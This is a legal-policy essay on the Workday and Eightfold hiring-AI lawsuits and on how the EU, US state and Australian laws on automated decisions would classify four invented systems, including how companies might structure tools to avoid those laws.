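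The order is limited, because the standard at this stage is close to mere plausibility and the only consequence is that applicants receive a notice. Workday said that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software in the period and warned of hundreds of millions of potential plaintiffs. More than 15,000 people have joined the case.

### The case in late 2026

No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, or that Workday was its customers' agent. The rulings so far mostly concern which claims may go forward, and the plaintiffs have won most of the important ones. In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Under that law, a company acting for an employer is directly liable for its own conduct, whether or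 not the employer is liable. The law can cover applicants in other states because the plaintiffs allege that Workday builds and runs its tools from its California headquarters. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether rejected applicants, as opposed to employees, can bring disparate impact claims over age (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). Workday has cited two federal appeals courts elsewhere that held they cannot, so this part of the case could still fail.

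The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", which is much what SCHUFA argued about its credit scores. It also makes several points about evidence:

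- For the overwhelming majority of the people who joined, nothing shows that its AI scored them at all.
- Two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and each customer switches them on and configures them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.
- The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not.

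The first is the most serious for the collective, since membership depends on it. The last proves little, though it sounds strong. Suppose employers interview 4 of every 100 older applicants without the software and 2 of every 100 with it. The software has halved their chances, but the applicants report 96 rejections or silences without it and 98 with it. Only interview rates for older and younger applicants, with the feature on and off, could settle the question. The missing ages are a real gap, although Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for them.

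Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### Applicant scores as consumer reports

A second lawsuit uses an older statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. On 20 January 2026, job applicants Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software rates applicants for large employers. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that Eightfold collects sensitive and often inaccurate information about applicants and scores them from 0 to 5. The plaintiffs argue that these scores are "consumer reports" under the Act.

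The Fair Credit Reporting Act, passed in 1970, defines a consumer report by its purpose, regardless of how it is produced. Broadly, a consumer report is information bearing on someone's creditworthiness, character, reputation or personal characteristics that a consumer reporting agency passes on, and that somebody uses, or expects to use, as a factor in decisions about credit, insurance or employment. This role test is broad because the information only has to be one factor in the decision. Because expected use is enough, a vendor can apply the definition before it makes a sale. Few modern statutes on automated decisions combine a broad role test with coverage of expected use.

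If the theory succeeds, employers would have to tell applicants about the score and get their authorisation before obtaining it. Applicants could dispute mistakes, and an employer that intended to reject someone because of the score would first have to give them a copy of the report. Eightfold allegedly failed to meet its own duties under the law. These requirements address secrecy and error more than bias, since an accurate, disclosed score can still disadvantage older applicants.

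The difficulty probably lies in the other half of the definition. A consumer reporting agency assembles or evaluates information about people in order to supply it to others. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, Eightfold compiles data from online sources, including social media profiles. If that is true, the company resembles a background-check firm. If it only scores what applicants submit, on the employer's instructions, it looks more like a tool the employer uses to assess its own candidates. An employer that writes its own points table is also outside the definition, because no third party reports anything.

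Eightfold disputes the claims (Fortune, 2026). The applicants filed in a California state court, and by April the case was in federal court (Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026). No court appears to have ruled on the theory by early December 2026.

### What general law leaves undone

Both lawsuits could cover software that works alongside a recruiter, and neither depends on the type of technology, whereas the EU's AI Act does. But existing law works slowly, through lawsuits. Mobley says the rejections began in 2017, and the hearing in March 2027 will decide only whether applicants can sue as a group. Existing law was also slow to stop Robodebt.

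Someone must also find out that software was involved. Mobley's best clue was a rejection email that arrived in the middle of the night, and a vendor could remove that clue by holding rejections until business hours. On Workday's figures, fewer than one in five of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had switched on a feature at issue, so an applicant who blames the software will often be wrong.

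Supporters of general law can answer that one plaintiff with a good clue is enough, because the court then orders disclosure and notice, and thousands of people who suspected nothing can join. That is roughly what happened here, and Workday's systems do hold the scores. But in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday need not hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege applied, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. So the threat of liability can make a vendor test its product, as supporters say, without anyone outside learning the result. New York City's audit duty is weak, but it does require employers to publish their audit results.

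General law also covers only the wrongs it already prohibits. If software misreads a nurse's degree and ranks her last, she has no discrimination claim unless such errors disproportionately affect a protected group. Protection can also weaken, as it did in April 2025 when President Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid relying on disparate impact as far as possible. Private plaintiffs can still sue, but with little prospect of federal help.

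Another complaint is that vendors get no clear line to follow. Lin left open whether a "fair" match counts as a denied recommendation, and a company designing a new screening tool cannot tell from her orders exactly when it becomes an agent. Supporters reply, with good reason, that the unclear boundary does little harm, because a vendor can avoid selling a biased tool without knowing whether it is an agent, and the employer has to obey the same prohibition anyway.

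The reply works for a prohibition, but it is much weaker for duties to register a tool, commission a yearly audit or notify every applicant. A company has to carry out and pay for these duties for each system in scope, even if its tools are fair. A legislature that wants to impose any of them has to specify which systems they cover.

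## Four systems tested against each definition

A law that requires registering a tool or notifying applicants must define which tools it covers, and current laws do this very differently. To show the differences, this section applies each definition to the same four invented systems.

- **A, the ranker.** An employer gets 500 applications for one job. A model trained on records of past hires puts them in order. A recruiter reads the top 20 files and invites six people to interview. Nobody opens the other 480.
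- **B, the points table.** A credit analyst at a bank writes twelve lines of points, such as 15 for three years at the same address. The bank's loan software adds up each applicant's points and refuses anyone with fewer than 60. Of 2,000 applicants a month, it refuses 700.
- **C, the summariser.** A language model reduces a 60-page benefits file to one page for the official who decides the claim. It gives no score or advice, but it chooses which facts come first. The official decides 25 claims a day, spending about 18 minutes on each.
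- **D, the agent.** An AI agent searches registers, collects evidence about a benefits claim and drafts a letter refusing it. An official signs the letter within a minute.

New York City's rule and California's civil rights regulations cover only jobs, the Platform Work Directive covers only platform workers, and California's privacy regulations exclude government benefits. The table leaves out these subject limits and shows whether each law's wording would otherwise cover the system. "Yes" means the law's duties or restrictions would apply, not that the system would be illegal. For the AI Act, it means the system would be high-risk.

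| Definition | A, ranker | B, points table | C, summariser | D, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | No | Probably | Yes |
| Article 22 GDPR after SCHUFA | Probably, for the 480 | Yes | Unclear | Probably |
| Platform Work Directive ("take or support") | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York City's rule | Yes | No | No | Probably |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
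| California's privacy regulations | Probably, for the 480 | Yes | Unclear | Probably |
| California's civil rights regulations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australia's disclosure duty | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |

### The contested answers

The ranker is difficult to classify because nobody opened the files of 480 applicants. Under SCHUFA, a court could treat their place in the ranking as the decision. Zweifel-Keegan points out that California's privacy regulations cover only the "provision or denial" of a job or service. An employer there could claim that it had not denied these applicants anything, but that argument looks weak once someone else has the job.

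Colorado's act also covers decisions on "selection for" a job, which fits a shortlist better. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives an example in which an employer's tool picks 10 of 87 applicants for interviews and the other 77 all get notices. The employer using the ranker would therefore owe 480 notices. It probably owes none to the 14 people the recruiter turned down after reading their files, since the ranking had favoured them. These answers assume that the recruiter always stops at file 20. If she reads on whenever the first 20 disappoint her, the ranking has less effect on the outcome.

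Whether the points table is covered depends on where its numbers came from, which is unknown. If the analyst chose them, neither the AI Act nor New York's rule applies. If the analyst ran a regression on past loans and used the rounded results, New York's rule probably applies, but the dispute over logistic regression makes it unclear whether the AI Act does.

Lenders have tried to exempt cut-offs like the bank's from Colorado's act. The American Financial Services Association (AFSA 2026) asked the attorney general to accept documented cut-offs for bankruptcy, late payment or credit scores as evidence that software did not materially influence a refusal. It argued that in such cases the software "merely replicates a manual rule-based decision". According to Crenshaw, the October draft accepted hard cut-offs. That makes sense for a bankruptcy, which is a fact about the applicant whether or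 not the bank uses software. But the bank's cut-off of 60 applies to a number that the software produced, so it can hardly show that the software didn't matter.

Colorado's attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November 2026, according to Staney (2026) in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. The passage Staney quotes presumes material influence if the company that uses the tool reviewed its output "before or during the decision-making process". That presumption may not cover the points table, because nobody at the bank looks at the score before the software issues a refusal. This would not help the bank, because the score plainly affects the outcome and so meets the statute's own test without any presumption.

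The summariser is the hardest of the four to classify. The European Commission would exempt software that files the documents in a visa application into folders, but only if it does not filter out or hide any of them, or rank them in a way that evaluates them. Choosing which facts an official reads first looks a lot like evaluative ranking, and a one-page summary of a 60-page file hides most of it unless the official goes back to the original. The case for an exemption is much stronger if the model always lists facts by date. Whether the AI Act exempts the summariser therefore depends on how the model orders the facts, which the vendor should be able to find out by testing it.

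Colorado's exclusion for summaries depends on whether the model makes an "other inference". In August the Colorado Department of Law proposed defining that phrase to include any "non-objective conclusion". A summary might open with two missed appointments and mention only near the end a consultant's letter explaining them. That order could be called a conclusion about what matters, and it could lead to a claimant losing her benefit. Colorado's act probably still excludes the summariser, because every summary has to put something first, and if order alone counted as an inference, the exclusion would cover no summaries.

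Under Article 22, California's privacy regulations and Australia's duty, much depends on whether the official opens the file. In 18 minutes she can check a few pages but can't read 60 properly. If she decides from the summary alone, the summary is a key factor in the decision, which is enough for Australia's duty to apply. In California's terms, she has also failed to analyse other relevant information. It is less certain that Article 22 would apply. SCHUFA was about a predictive score, and a summary need not predict anything, so a court would have to extend the ruling to selections of facts.

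New York's rule fails for a simpler reason, since a page of prose is not a score, classification or recommendation.

The agent's letter, however, is effectively a recommendation, and the European Commission's draft treats a specific recommendation as decisive. New York's rule probably covers it too, if the official relies on nothing else. Under Article 22 and California's privacy regulations, the answer depends on what the official knew during that minute. If the agent attached 45 pages of evidence, the official can't have weighed them in that time. If she interviewed the claimant the day before and the letter records what she had already concluded, a minute is enough. A log of signing times would therefore be strong but not conclusive evidence against the agency.

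### Five ways of escaping

A company or agency that wanted to avoid these laws could try five things. The table lists the definitions each would get around and those it might get around in some circumstances. Definitions not listed are unaffected.

| Way of escaping | Defeats | Might defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the model with a points table | AI Act and New York, if no trace of the model remains | Colorado, if the table is in a spreadsheet that a person analyses |
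| Add a nominal reviewer | None | Article 22 and California's privacy regulations, if nobody investigates; Colorado, for a spreadsheet |
| Lower the score's stated weight | New York | Colorado |
| Split the tool between vendors | New York | AI Act, Article 22 |
| Forbid the use in the terms of service | AI Act and Colorado, for the vendor only | None |

**Replacing the model.** Suppose the ranker's vendor finds that twelve features largely determine its model's rankings and has an employee type them up as a table of points. If the table puts 17 of the same 20 people at the top, three applications are read in place of three others, and nothing changes for the other 494 applicants. An inspector who found the old model could argue that data still determined the table, especially under New York's rule, which includes the words "at least in part". But if the vendor deletes the model, an inspector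 could not distinguish its case from that of the bank's analyst, who never had one. The role tests in the other laws still apply because they do not depend on how anyone arrived at the points.

**Adding a nominal reviewer.** The bank could pay a clerk to approve its 700 monthly refusals, which would take less than four hours a month at 20 seconds each. On paper, this would not take the bank's system outside any of the eight definitions. The Amsterdam court would call the clerk's role symbolic, and California's regulations require the reviewer to do some analysis. In practice, the bank might still avoid regulation if nobody checked the clerk's timestamps, which would show how short each review was.

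In Colorado the clerk could even hurt the bank, because a person who looks at the score before the refusal brings it within the presumption that Staney quotes. If the twelve lines were in a spreadsheet, the clerk would instead give the bank an argument that the spreadsheet "requires human analysis" and falls under the exclusion. A court should reject that argument when the clerk analyses nothing.

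**Lowering the stated weight.** The employer using the ranker could announce a new formula in which the model counts for 30 percent, a complete application form for 35 percent and meeting the minimum requirements for 35 percent. If 450 of the 500 applicants get full marks on both of the other criteria and the rest get zero on at least one, each of the 450 has at least 70 points out of 100, and nobody else can have more than 65. The top 20 therefore all come from the 450, and the model alone determines which 20 make the list and which 430 don't, despite its stated weight of 30 percent.

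New York's rule excludes this tool unless the city interprets "weight" as actual effect. In Colorado, Crenshaw has asked the attorney general to make the central question whether other factors played a "significantly larger role". Under that test, the attorney general could answer the employer only with arithmetic like that above. The weight doesn't matter under the AI Act, which classifies the ranker by its purpose and type of output. It doesn't matter under Article 22 either, because courts applying it look at what happened to people with low scores.

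**Splitting the tool.** The agency could replace the agent with three products from three companies. The first collects evidence, the second applies fixed rules and marks the claim "refuse", and the third drafts the letter. The second product is not AI, so the Commission's draft on split systems might not cover the three products together, and the other two companies can say their products only gather information or write letters. The better argument is that the third product still turns the mark into a refusal, but a vendor could contest that.

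Splitting a score in two also avoids New York's comparison of weights. Under Article 22, SCHUFA covers the case where one company produces a score and one lender relies on it. With three suppliers, though, the official may not draw strongly on any single result, and the case would again depend on the official's signature.

The Colorado General Assembly anticipated some of this. A company that makes a component for a covered tool counts as a developer, unless someone built the component into the tool without the company's "actual knowledge". The August draft would also require a company that builds on another's covered tool to collect and pass on the original maker's documentation. The agency that runs the chain has its own duties regardless. A split also doesn't avoid the Australian duty or either set of California regulations, because they apply to whoever uses the tools.

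The summariser's maker could ban the use of its model in benefits decisions. If its marketing is consistent with the ban, it is not the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act. In Colorado it would owe customers no documentation, because a developer has that duty only if the tool was marketed, configured or sold for such decisions, and it would be liable for discrimination only if customers used the tool as intended. If an official pastes in a claimant's file anyway, all the duties fall on the agency, which knows much less about the model than its maker does and may not know that its staff use it.

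### Who must know what, and when

The next table shows what each party has to find out in order to apply each definition.

| Definition | Vendor, before sale | User, at deployment | Court or regulator, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | How the tool was built, its purpose and its tasks | Whether it is giving the tool a new purpose | The vendor's written assessment |
| Article 22 | How strongly customers will rely on the output, which it can only estimate | Whether staff really decide | Refusal rates, review times, what reviewers knew |
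| New York City's rule | Whether a computer set the weights, and the kind of output | The weight of every criterion | The employer's formula, if it has one |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Whether it markets the tool for such decisions | Whether the output influenced each refusal | Evidence that rebuts the presumption |
| California's privacy regulations | Very little | Whether reviewers meet the three requirements | What reviewers actually did |
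| "Take or support" and "facilitates" | Which decisions the tool is meant for | That it uses the tool in such decisions | The same fact |
| Australia's disclosure duty | Very little | Whether the output is a key factor | How staff used the output |

The AI Act is the only law under which a vendor can usually complete the classification by itself. The ranker's maker doesn't need to know whether a recruiter stops at file 20 or reads every file. Classification is just as easy for the user under the two broadest role tests, because an employer knows whether it uses a ranking to hire people. The laws in the middle of the table are harder to apply because they depend on how much the output counted in the decision.

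In Colorado, the user has to make that judgment repeatedly. The employer using the ranker has 30 days after its decision to work out which of the 494 people it did not interview are owed a disclosure. To give users some of the vendor's knowledge, the act requires developers to supply instructions for monitoring the tool, and the Colorado Department of Law's August draft says these should cover collecting aggregate data where appropriate. The same draft treats a company as in breach if it can't explain how the tool influenced a refusal. An official who signs the agent's letters without reading the evidence would leave her agency unable to give that explanation.

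Responsibility is harder to assign when one company uses the software and another is the employer. In its August notice, the Colorado Department of Law asked the public who should carry the duties if a staffing agency runs the tool and an employer relies on the result. The staffing agency knows what the software did, but only the employer knows whether it considered other candidates.

A court has better evidence than either of them if somebody kept it. Colorado requires companies to keep for three years the records needed to show compliance. For the human review that a rejected person can request, the August draft added requirements to record timestamps, the evidence available to the reviewer and written reasons. It did not require the same record of the original decision, on which the agent's official spends a minute. A log of what she did in that minute, including whether she opened the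 evidence, would settle most disputes about the agent. The equivalent for the ranker is a record of which files the recruiter opened, and for the points table, a note of who chose the numbers.

A log is not enough to check the summariser's influence, because an official may open the file, read the right pages and still be swayed by the facts listed first. The agency could test for this by having the model put the facts in a random order for half the claims and comparing refusal rates. If officials refuse about 30 percent of claims, reliably detecting a rise to 34 percent takes roughly 2,100 claims in each half. An office with ten such officials decides that many in about 17 working days. None of the eight laws requires such a trial, and without one the vendor, the agency and the courts can't tell how much the order of the facts matters.
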